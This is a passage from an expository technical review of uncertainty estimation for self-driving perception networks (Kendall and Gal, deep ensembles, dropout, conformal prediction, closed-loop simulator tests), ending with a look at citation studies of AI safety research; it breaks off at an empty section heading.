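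A network may be unsure of a pedestrian's distance because the image is blurred, or because it has rarely seen pedestrians in such a place. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied to computer vision a distinction already familiar in structural engineering, between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training images of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data should reduce it. The paper opens with a fatal crash from 2016, in which a driver-assistance system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky, and suggests that the crash might have been prevented if the system had reported high uncertainty.

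Their method estimates aleatoric uncertainty by giving the network a second output. For each pixel i, it predicts a value ŷᵢ, such as the distance to the surface shown there, and a variance σᵢ². With D pixels and true values yᵢ, the loss is

L = (1/D) Σᵢ [ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) + ½ log σᵢ² ]

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a bell curve with mean ŷᵢ and variance σᵢ² gives to the true value, leaving out a constant. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the same loss for predicting numbers. The images don't need uncertainty labels, because the network learns the variance from the size of its errors.

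Suppose that the network is typically wrong by 4 metres on distant hedges. If it predicts a standard deviation of 1 metre, the loss is 8. At 4 metres the loss is 1.89, and at 20 metres it is 3.02. Setting the slope of the loss with respect to σ² to zero confirms that the lowest point is where σ² equals the squared error:

−(y − ŷ)² / (2σ⁴) + 1 / (2σ²) = 0, so σ² = (y − ŷ)²

The network cannot know its error on a new image, so it learns the average squared error for images that look similar.

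The second output also changes how the network learns. Raising the predicted standard deviation from 1 metre to 4 divides the weight of the squared error by 16, so pixels that are inherently hard to judge or wrongly labelled influence training less. The log σ² term penalises high uncertainty, which stops the network from reducing its loss by predicting a large σ everywhere. In practice, the network predicts s = log σ², which avoids dividing by zero. Kendall and Gal also replaced the squared error with the absolute error in their experiments, which usually worked better.

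Classification needs a different arrangement, because a label has no squared error. The network predicts a mean fₖ and a standard deviation σₖ for each logit. The software adds random noise to the logits many times, applies the softmax each time, and averages the results:

p = (1/T) Σₜ softmax(f + σ · noiseₜ)

More noise makes the average less confident. The random draws happen after the last layer, so the network itself runs only once.

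To estimate epistemic uncertainty as well, Kendall and Gal ran the network 50 times with dropout. The total variance is then

Var(y) ≈ [ (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ȳ² ] + (1/T) Σₜ σₜ²

The bracketed term is the epistemic uncertainty and the last term is the aleatoric uncertainty. This formula replaces the fixed noise term in the 2015 formula with an estimate for each pixel. The ensemble formula can be rearranged into the same two parts, with separate networks in place of dropout runs.

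### What did each kind of uncertainty add?

Kendall and Gal tested their method on road scenes from CamVid, which has 367 training images and 233 test images taken by day and at dusk, and on indoor scenes from NYUv2. They also estimated depth from single images in Make3D, whose distances come from a laser scanner. Segmentation scores are mean intersection over union. For each class, the number of pixels assigned to it by both the network and the correct labelling is divided by the number assigned to it by at least one of them. The score is the average of these ratios across classes, expressed as a percentage.

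| Test | Neither | Aleatoric only | Epistemic only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road scenes, segmentation score | 67.1 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| Indoor scenes, segmentation score | 36.5 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| Depth, average relative error | 0.167 | 0.149 | 0.162 | 0.149 |
| Depth, root-mean-square error | 3.92 m | 3.93 m | 3.87 m | 4.08 m |

The road-scene score was a record at the time, but it was only 0.4 points higher than the same network scored without modelling uncertainty, and the paper gives no margins of error. Modelling aleatoric uncertainty helped more than modelling epistemic uncertainty on three of the four measures. The combined model did worst on root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. Better accuracy is therefore a weak reason to use the method in a car. A stronger reason would be that the uncertainty estimates show where the network is likely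 to be wrong.

The paper's pictures support this. Aleatoric uncertainty was high at the edges of objects, on reflective surfaces and far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty was high for things rare in the training data, including people in one of the depth images. In one road scene, the network failed to recognise a footpath, and only the epistemic uncertainty rose there.

Kendall and Gal then varied the amount of training data and tested the depth network on unfamiliar indoor images.

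| Training images | Test images | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| All of Make3D | Indoor scenes | 0.461 | 4.87 |

More training data reduced the epistemic variance by almost two-thirds and left the aleatoric variance nearly unchanged, as the definitions predict. Only the epistemic variance rose on the indoor scenes. For the network trained on all the data, it was 4.87 on those scenes, still lower than the 7.73 on familiar images for the network trained on a quarter of the data. A developer who retrains a network with more data would therefore have to reset any variance threshold used to flag unfamiliar images.

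The segmentation results fit the theory less well. When the network trained on road scenes received indoor images, its epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but its aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. This contradicts the paper's statement that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for unfamiliar images. Kendall and Gal also found that each kind of uncertainty, when modelled alone, ranked pixels in much the same order. They concluded that each partly makes up for the other when it is missing. Later researchers have questioned whether the two can be separated at all.

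On a graphics card of the time, the network took 150 milliseconds to process an image of 640 by 480 pixels. The aleatoric estimate added almost nothing to this, but 50 dropout runs often made it 50 times slower. At 7.5 seconds per image, a car moving at 50 km/h would travel about 100 metres before the result was ready. Gal and Ghahramani had pointed out that the runs can be done in parallel with no delay, but this network used dropout in every layer, and the graphics card had too little memory for that. Networks with dropout only in their last few layers need much less computation, because the earlier layers run only once.

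In 2017, developers could estimate aleatoric uncertainty in real time. Kendall and Gal considered epistemic uncertainty necessary for recognising situations unlike those in a network's training data, but they left a fast method for estimating it to future research.

### Splitting the uncertainty of a classification

For class probabilities, the entropy H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, used earlier to derive temperature scaling, gives a similar split. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If p̄ is the average of the members' answers, then

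total = H(p̄)

aleatoric = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

epistemic = total − aleatoric

Suppose that two networks look at the kerb at dusk and choose between "pedestrian" and "empty road". In the first case, one answers (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each network's own answer has an entropy of only

−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325

so 0.325 nats are aleatoric and the remaining 0.368 are epistemic. In the second case, both networks answer (0.5, 0.5). The total is again 0.693 nats, but each network's own entropy is also 0.693, so none of the uncertainty is epistemic.

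| Answers of the two networks | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0.99) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two cases have the same average answer, so software that receives only the average cannot tell them apart. The third case is the dangerous one because, if there is a pedestrian at the kerb, both networks are wrong in the same way and neither part of the uncertainty gives a warning.

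The epistemic part is also a direct measure of disagreement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested adding up the KL divergences between each member's answer and the average. Dividing that sum by the number of members gives exactly the epistemic part:

(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

In the first case, each network's divergence from the average is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, which is again 0.368.

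### What could a planner do with it?

An uncertainty estimate makes driving safer only if the rest of the software uses it. In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues argued that each module should accept probabilities from the module before it and pass on probabilities instead of a single answer.

In one imagined case, a driverless car approaches a junction as an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path. The perception network detects the oncoming car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If the network passes only its most likely answer to the prediction module, the module predicts that the other car will go straight. If the network also passes on its uncertainty, the module can calculate the chance of a blocked path. For example, if the software gives a 90% probability that the oncoming car exists and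 a 30% probability that an existing car will turn, the chance of a blocked path is 27%. That is high enough to justify slowing down, even though the oncoming car is more likely to go straight.

McAllister and colleagues recommend making the final decision by choosing the action with the best expected result. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down, and slowing down would prevent it, slowing down is worthwhile whenever the probability of a collision is above 0.1%. The calculation has to count delay as a harm, because a car that minimised only the risk of collision would never move.

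This approach also lets the car act to reduce its uncertainty, for example by moving to get a better view. McAllister and colleagues do not set out separate responses to the two kinds of uncertainty, but their definitions suggest some. In both cases at the kerb, the car should first slow down, because the chance of a pedestrian is 50% either way, but what it should do next may depend on the kind of uncertainty.

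If both networks output (0.5, 0.5), the image is probably ambiguous. More training images of the same kind would not help, but a better measurement might, so the planner could wait for a closer view or rely more on lidar and radar. If the networks' outputs conflict, the training data probably covered such scenes poorly. A clearer picture may not help, so the planner could keep a wide distance from the object, whatever it is, or ask a human for help. The developers could also save the images, label them and add them to the training set, which should reduce this kind of uncertainty in later versions.

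Passing probabilities through the whole system was difficult in 2017. A perception network can pass on many random samples of its output, but McAllister and colleagues thought this had limited use in real time. They also knew of no research on predicting road users' movements from uncertain detections. They wanted every module to use Bayesian deep learning, partly because the uncertainties from ensembles "cannot necessarily be combined together in a meaningful way".

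Their junction example is a thought experiment, and the paper contains no driving tests. Gal and Ghahramani had tested decisions based on dropout in a simple simulation, where an agent collected rewards by steering towards some coloured circles and away from others. The agent using dropout reached a given level of reward after 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for the standard method. But uncertainty helped there because it led the agent to try actions whose results it could not yet predict, and a car in traffic should usually avoid such actions.

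The junction example also assumes that the perception network's output expresses some uncertainty. If the network gives the turn a probability of 0.01% instead of 30%, the chance of a blocked path falls below the 0.1% threshold, and the car drives on as if it had received only the most likely answer.

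## Do the uncertainty estimates hold up when conditions change?

Good uncertainty estimates matter most to a planner when the road looks unlike the training data. The early papers mostly tested their estimates on familiar images or on completely unrelated ones, such as letters shown to a digit classifier. Fog, blur and dusk fall between these extremes. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared the main methods under such intermediate conditions.

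### Calibration under growing shift

Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of corruption from Hendrycks and Dietterich, each at five levels of severity. Their ensembles had ten networks, and they ran their dropout networks 128 times per image. They fitted the temperature for temperature scaling on clean images, as a developer would before releasing a car.

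The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The median is the error on a typical corrupted test set, and a quarter of the corrupted test sets had errors above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, no correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
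| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both worsened for every method as the corruptions became more severe. Temperature scaling worked well for mild corruptions, but it uses a single number fitted on clean images, which can't correct for the growing gap between confidence and accuracy as severity increases. Ensembles held up best under severe corruption. On ImageNet, the upper quartile of their calibration error was less than half that of any other method in the table.

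On ImageNet, dropout made the probabilities better calibrated but slightly less useful overall. It reduced the median ECE from 0.102 to 0.043 but raised the median Brier score, which also reflects how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, from 0.733 to 0.754. Lower is better for both measures. The ensemble improved both, with a Brier score of 0.667.

The better methods need many networks or runs for each image. Using dropout only in the last layer avoids most of this extra computation, but on CIFAR-10 it left calibration slightly worse than no correction. Five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, as in the original ensemble paper.

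The ranking did not hold on every kind of data. On 37 million records of online advertisements, with some of the inputs scrambled, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble, at 0.100, did no better than a single network, while dropout reached 0.085. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, a method that learns a mean and a spread for every weight did best, but it was hard to train on larger tasks. Results on digits, which several of the early papers relied on, therefore did not reliably predict results on the other tests.

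Balaji Lakshminarayanan, who introduced deep ensembles, also co-wrote this comparison, so a test by a separate group is useful, especially one on driving data.

### The same comparison on street scenes

In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on two driving tasks. To test them under changed conditions, they trained every network on computer-generated images and tested it on real ones. One task was street-scene segmentation, with 2,975 computer-generated images for training and 500 real Cityscapes images for testing. The other was depth completion, in which a network uses a camera image and lidar distances for about 4% of its pixels to estimate the distance at the rest.

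One of their measures is how well the uncertainty ranks pixels by error. Software discards the most uncertain pixels first. If the uncertainty is informative, the average error of the remaining pixels should fall almost as fast as it would if the software discarded the pixels with the largest true errors first. A network can do well on this measure while understating all its errors, so the researchers also measured calibration.

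Ensembles gave more reliable estimates than dropout on both tasks. In depth completion, adding networks to the ensemble improved its calibration, but adding dropout runs worsened calibration. In segmentation, both methods improved, but the ensemble went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident, while dropout remained somewhat overconfident.

Gustafsson and colleagues attribute the ensemble's advantage over dropout to the variety that random starting weights create among its members. They accept that carefully tuning dropout might close the gap on a particular task. They see the amount of computation required as the main drawback of both methods.

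### Does dropout's spread shrink with more data?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as a model receives more data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the spread of dropout's predictions stays the same if a developer duplicates the whole training set. Duplicating every example leaves the average training loss unchanged, so training produces the same weights, and the dropout rate is fixed in advance. The researchers call their case "somewhat contrived", but the problem also appears with new data.

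Suppose a network has to learn one number, the distance to a post, from n laser readings. The readings average 20 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The network has 100 units that each output 1, all with the same weight w, and dropout switches off each unit with a probability of 0.1. On average 90 units stay on, so the mean output is 90w. The variance of the output is 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 × w², or 9w². Without weight decay, the average squared error is

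(20 − 90w)² + 9w² + 4

where the 4 comes from the noise in the readings. The lowest point is at w ≈ 0.222, which gives outputs with a mean of 19.98 metres and a standard deviation of 3w, or 0.67 metres. The number of readings does not appear in the calculation. A Bayesian estimate that starts with no strong belief about the distance has a standard deviation of 2/√n.

| Readings | Bayesian uncertainty | Dropout's spread |
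|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 m | 0.67 m |
| 100 | 0.2 m | 0.67 m |
| 10,000 | 0.02 m | 0.67 m |

Dropout understates the uncertainty after four readings and overstates it more than thirtyfold after 10,000.

In a real network, new data also changes the weights, which can shrink the spread, as it did in Kendall and Gal's depth network. The objection is that the method doesn't ensure that the spread shrinks at the right rate.

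Researchers have tried to fix this by learning the dropout rate from the data. In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), the learned rates for a digit classifier fell as the training set grew, and reached zero in the first two layers. Osband and colleagues replied that learning the rate improves the approximation but doesn't guarantee how fast it improves or how close it comes to the exact Bayesian answer. *Optimal Transport Dropout for Structured Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) describes a variant whose spread narrows as data is added. When tested on a physics problem rather than a driving task, its typical error was about 25% lower than that of Monte Carlo dropout.

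### Does an ensemble add more than one larger network would?

Ensembles performed best in the 2019 comparisons, but an ensemble has more weights than a single network of the same design. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* whether one larger network could perform as well.

One study compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network of similar overall performance. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

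The researchers then examined disagreement between the individual networks, which is supposed to reveal unfamiliar images. Disagreement rose on shifted images, but it was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally unsure. In a car, a monitor based on disagreement may therefore add little to one that simply checks whether each network is unsure.

Ovadia and colleagues, by contrast, doubled the number of filters in their single networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or severe corruption. The two results may be compatible, because Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that already matched the ensemble on familiar images, and doubling a network's width does not guarantee such a match.

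Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a dependable way to improve a network, since training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. They dispute the belief that an ensemble gives special protection against changed conditions. Across many designs, an ensemble performed about as well on shifted images as would be expected of a single network that did equally well on familiar images. The shifted images showed the same classes as the training data, so these results are weaker evidence about objects from outside those classes, such as a horse in a city street.

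### Can more data always reduce epistemic uncertainty?

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) used the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to choose informative training examples. This assumes that more data can reduce the epistemic part. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty and the usual formula for it can contradict each other.

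The puzzle used in the proof can be restated as a driving example. Suppose some cities install a new roadside lamp that means either "stop" or "go", and both meanings are equally likely beforehand. All the training images come from a city without these lamps. The uncertainty about the lamp's meaning is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Under the entropy formula, all of it is epistemic, because someone who knew the rule would have no uncertainty left. By the definition, it is not epistemic, because even a million more images from the same city would leave it at 0.693, although one labelled image from a city with the lamps would reduce it to zero.

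Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into the part that more data from the same source can remove and the part that only data from a different source can remove. The boundary is gradual in practice. If one training image in a million shows the lamp, a developer needs on the order of a million images for the model to learn what the lamp means.

Engineers could reply that they only mean that some data, from somewhere, would reduce the uncertainty. Young accepts that many would say this, but points out that they often act on the stricter definition. Kendall and Gal, for example, supported their uncertainty estimates by showing that the estimates fell as the training set grew. The distinction affects what data a carmaker collects. Labelling the images in which the car encountered the lamp would help, but recording more hours on the old routes would not.

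Young credits a 2025 ICLR blog post by Michael Kirchhof and colleagues with informally working through paradoxes about reducibility. In structural engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had already argued in 2009 that the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the choice of model.

Young also criticizes the use of ensemble disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. For example, a model might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and have one training example, with inputs (1, 0) and the answer 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on that example. For the new input (1, 1), each member of an ensemble predicts 3 plus its own random starting value of w₂. If the developer drew the starting values with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of the predictions is 0.01. With a standard deviation of 1, the variance is 1, so the reported uncertainty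 is 100 times as large even though the data is the same.

The disagreement in this example is still informative, since all the members agree on an input such as (2, 0), which lies in the direction the data covers. Disagreement can rank inputs within one ensemble, but its size has no fixed meaning. As a partial remedy, Osband and colleagues had proposed adding a fixed, untrained random network to each member so that the developer can choose the initial disagreement.

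Disagreement between networks can also vanish while epistemic uncertainty remains. Young trained eight small networks on a noisy version of the puzzle, in which the true epistemic uncertainty was always 0.368 nats. When both rules are equally likely, an answer of 50% has the lowest average loss, so every network learned to give it, and their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035. This result applies to networks that learn from many versions of a problem, with the rule drawn again each time. An ordinary ensemble trained on one dataset is closer to the example with two weights.

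### What happens when a car acts on its uncertainty?

Research on vehicle perception still uses methods from the early papers. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) lists Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and evidential learning, in which a single network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities. Researchers have applied such methods to segmentation, detection and depth estimation, but they mainly use the uncertainty estimates as a diagnostic and rarely pass them to the software that plans and controls the car.

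In a closed-loop test, the uncertainty estimate can change how the car drives, and so what it sees next. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) ran one in the CARLA simulator in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. Their car had to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The 54 scenarios combined three road shapes, three controllers and six weather conditions. The car was safe in all of them when it had perfect information about its surroundings, but with ordinary perception networks it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in 45, including every scenario with fog and rain.

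The researchers then added a small Bayesian network that works on the output of the perception networks instead of the image:

1. The perception networks report the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car's offset from the lane centre and its heading.
2. The Bayesian network draws many sets of weights and produces a range of true states that could lie behind that report.
3. The software picks the most dangerous state in the range and passes it to the controller.

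If the reported distance is 22 metres but the true distance could be anywhere from 18 to 25, the car behaves as if it were 18.

This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. In those 33, the extra caution made the car take only 2.8% longer on average than it would have with perfect perception. In the other 12, the researchers found moments when the true state lay outside the predicted range. On separate test data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

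The result shows that an uncertainty estimate can prevent simulated crashes, but the test conditions were favourable. Miao and colleagues had trained the Bayesian network on three hours of driving in the same simulator, on the same three road shapes and in 20 kinds of weather, so it had already learned how the perception networks fail in fog. Estimating uncertainty reliably would be harder for a car whose training data included no fog.

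Manchingal and colleagues used a real vehicle, a small driverless racing car that follows a track marked by cones. A classifier sorted the road ahead into seven types, from a hard left turn to a hard right turn, and the car slowed down when the entropy of the prediction was high. The maximum entropy was 2.81, which would mean the classifier gave all seven types equal probability. The car kept its full requested speed when entropy was below 2.2, dropped to 60% of that speed between 2.4 and 2.6, and cut the throttle at 2.6 or above.

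They chose a random-set network, which can assign belief to a group of classes, such as "medium or hard left", without splitting that belief between the individual classes. It classified 75.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 67.9% for a standard network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, the car drove slowly for most of the run and often almost stopped. On a normal track, it mostly kept its speed but slowed in the tighter bends, where it at times nearly stopped.

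Near-stops on a normal track would be dangerous in traffic, though some caution was reasonable because the classifier was wrong on a quarter of ordinary images. Manchingal and colleagues do not report how often the car slowed unnecessarily, how much warning it had or how much computation the method required. They also do not show that the car would have left the track if it had not slowed down. Neither closed-loop test establishes that the warnings came early enough for a car at road speed. A detector that raises its uncertainty half a second before impact would score well on recorded images but leave the planner too little time to react.

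### Does conformal prediction answer the objections?

Conformal prediction turns a network's output into a range, or a set of labels, that contains the truth with a chosen probability. It makes no assumption about how the network works, so disputes about dropout and ensembles do not affect its guarantee. For distances, the simplest version works as follows:

1. Run the trained network on n labelled examples that it has not seen, and record the size of each error.
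2. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and find the error that ranks (n + 1)(1 − α) from the smallest, rounding the rank up.
3. For each new image, report the network's answer plus or minus that error.

With 19 examples and a miss rate of 10%, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 1.5 metres and the network places a pedestrian 20 metres away, the range is 18.5 to 21.5 metres. The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the 18 smallest at least 90% of the time.

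Changed weather breaks the condition that the new image comes from the same source. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and fog doubles their standard deviation. A range that contained the truth 90% of the time in clear weather would then contain it only 59% of the time. Some extensions reweight the held-out examples, but developers must then know how the conditions have changed. Others widen the range after recent misses. That can work for predicting where another car will be in two seconds, because the sensors can soon measure its actual position, but an overlooked pedestrian may never be recorded as a miss.

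The guarantee is also an average over all images. If a tenth of the images show dusk and the rest show daylight, a range that contains the true value 95% of the time by day and 45% of the time at dusk still contains it 90% of the time overall. Developers can calibrate separately for dusk if they have enough labelled examples, but they can't do this for conditions they haven't thought of. Like calibration, the guarantee does not cover pedestrians the detector missed.

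Even where conformal prediction's guarantee holds, 90% coverage may be too low for a car that makes many predictions per second. In Miao and colleagues' simulation, which used a different method, the ranges also contained the true value about 90% of the time, yet 12 of the 45 dangerous scenarios ended in a collision or a lane departure.

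## What do citations show about the influence of these papers?

Researchers had cited Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper on adversarial examples more than 6,000 times by early 2022, according to *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The count shows that the paper is well known, but not how those researchers used it.

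### How CSET mapped the field

CSET maintains a map of science that sorts papers into clusters according to which papers cite one another, whatever words they use. Toner and Acharya searched it for research on three topics: robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning (letting a model infer its goal from people). They narrowed the clusters down in three steps:

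1. They chose keywords for each topic and listed every cluster in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. This gave 42 clusters.
2. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each cluster and kept 13 clusters.
3. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the sample was relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

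Three of the eight clusters were about robustness. The estimated shares of relevant papers have a margin of error of ten percentage points.

| Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Relevant to robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Making adversarial examples and defending against them | 4,406 | 96% |
| Adversarial examples, tampering with training data, hidden "backdoors" in networks | 967 | 82% |
| Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |

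The first cluster, which is almost entirely about adversarial examples, holds 72% of the papers in the table. The two most cited papers in the three clusters were the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues and the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. Toner and Acharya call the most cited papers in an area "foundational" because these usually seem to have become its standard references. The label is based on citation counts, not on a study of how later researchers used the papers.

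The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. They grew slowly from about 2015 and rapidly from about 2017. Output from both the United States and China rose quickly between 2018 and 2020, with the United States clearly ahead. In interpretability, by contrast, the European Union came a close second and China was much further behind.

The timing is weak evidence that the two papers started a new field, because research on interpretability also grew rapidly in the same years, when deep learning as a whole was expanding. The field was also still small, with the eight clusters together making up less than 1% of the roughly 1.9 million papers in AI clusters.

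### Do attacks dominate the field, or only the search?

Toner and Acharya define robustness broadly, to include both resistance to attacks and reliable behaviour in settings unlike the training data, but their search terms were narrower. The robustness keywords were "adversarial learning", "adversarial example", "machine learning security", "safe exploration", "safety margin", "error correction", "graceful degradation" and three spellings of "failsafe".

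Toner and Acharya drew partly on a DeepMind description of safety research, which lists three robustness problems: distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration. They searched for the last two but left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the term in many areas of machine learning. They also had no search term for uncertainty, calibration or out-of-distribution detection.

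A cluster of 1,000 papers on calibration would therefore have reached the list of 42 only if at least 50 of them contained a phrase chosen for some other subject. The later steps could only remove clusters. Toner and Acharya acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the keywords. They also suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. This suggestion cannot be tested with their data, because the search could have missed those problems even if many people were working on them.

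Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched for distributional shift as a separate topic. They used three databases, covered papers up to 2019, and adjusted their queries until about 90% of the results were relevant. Interpretability contributed most to the growth of the field. Adversarial robustness also grew strongly, while distributional shift was one of several small topics just emerging. This seems to confirm that attacks received more attention than distributional shift. But a query strict enough to return mostly relevant papers will miss many that describe the same problem in other words, such as a paper on detecting cars in fog.

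A second CSET study, *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), was broader. It used 13 search terms from a US government framework for managing AI risk, including "reliability", "safety" and "robustness", and kept the 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers used one of these terms in the title or abstract. CSET had redrawn its map between the two studies, but the 18 clusters included the closest matches to all three robustness clusters of 2022. They also included a cluster on Bayesian deep learning and uncertainty estimation, a subject that the first study seems to have missed because of its keywords.

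Attacks still took up more of the list than uncertainty did. Toney and Probasco put six of the 18 clusters under the heading "adversarial attacks", but three of those are about people fooling face or iris recognition with fake or blended images, which is a different problem from tiny changes to pixels.

They also counted how many clusters contained at least one AI paper using each term. "Robustness" appeared in 8,758 clusters and "fairness" in 958. Robustness is thus a concern across much of AI research, and a search limited to clusters where the word is concentrated will miss a lot of relevant work. Papers on pedestrian detection in bad weather, for example, may well be in clusters about driving. ETO's *Who cares about trust?*, a summary from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, counts 29,858 articles in the 18 clusters over five years and says relevant articles almost certainly exist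 elsewhere on the map.

The best check is *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026), which used no safety keywords. Huang used software to group all 36,113 papers submitted to the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2025 by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Adversarial robustness was the third largest of 113 topics, with 1,000 papers, behind neural network optimisation (1,844) and image generation with diffusion models (1,072). None of the ten largest topics, each of which had at least 572 papers, was devoted to uncertainty, calibration or distribution shift.

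The software left a third of the submissions without a topic, and it may have split research on uncertainty among several topics. Huang's figures still suggest that there was more research on attacks and defences than on those neighbouring subjects, at least at this conference. The stronger impression from 2022, that robustness research is mostly about attacks, is due in large part to the search terms.

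Nicholas Carlini, who helped break defensive distillation, keeps a running count of papers on adversarial examples. Yan and Yin reproduce a chart of its growth as a sign of huge interest, and add that the field may be running out of valuable scientific problems. The count covers only this subject, so it can't be used to compare the amount of research on attacks with the amount on uncertainty or distribution shift.

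### Which papers do researchers cite most?

Toney and Probasco also listed the ten works cited most often by papers in their 18 clusters. Five of the ten are about adversarial examples. This table shows four of those five, with the citation counts published in July 2023.

| Paper | References from the 18 clusters |
|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* | 4,139 |
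| Szegedy and colleagues, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* | 3,674 |
| Mądry and colleagues, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* | 2,669 |
| Kurakin and colleagues, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* | 2,288 |

These figures are lower than the papers' total citations because they leave out references from every other cluster. Carlini and Wagner's paper may rank above the paper that reported the original discovery because it supplied attacks that anyone proposing a defence has reason to test against and cite. In 2024, ICLR named the paper by Szegedy and colleagues runner-up for the conference's first Test of Time Award.

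The paper by Goodfellow and colleagues had more than 6,000 citations in total by early 2022 but is missing from the top ten, probably again because of the search terms. All ten listed works use at least one of the 13 terms in their title or abstract, and the abstract of Goodfellow's paper uses none. No paper on calibration or uncertainty made the list either, but the same filter could have excluded one, so the list is weak evidence of how often researchers cite that work.

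A further difficulty is that a much-cited paper may not have changed what anyone does. Huang tried to measure such changes directly. From chains of citations, software learns two lists of numbers for each paper, p for its position relative to earlier work and f for its position relative to later work. The score is

Δ = 1 − (f · p) / (‖f‖ ‖p‖)

The score is close to zero if later work continues in the direction of earlier work, and higher if the paper changes that direction. It was fairly good at identifying the 2% of submissions that other submissions cited most, with an AUROC of 83%. But it ranked one award-winning paper on image generation below about three-quarters of the others, because the research that followed stayed close to what the paper had built on.

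The ranking of individual papers was also unstable. When Huang repeated the calculation with fewer citation chains, processed in a different order, the new rankings correlated only weakly and negatively with the original (between −0.18 and −0.10). Huang therefore relies only on patterns across many papers. The study could not have ranked the two oldest papers on adversarial examples, because its data begin in 2017 and include only citations between ICLR submissions.

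### What does a citation in a driving paper mean?

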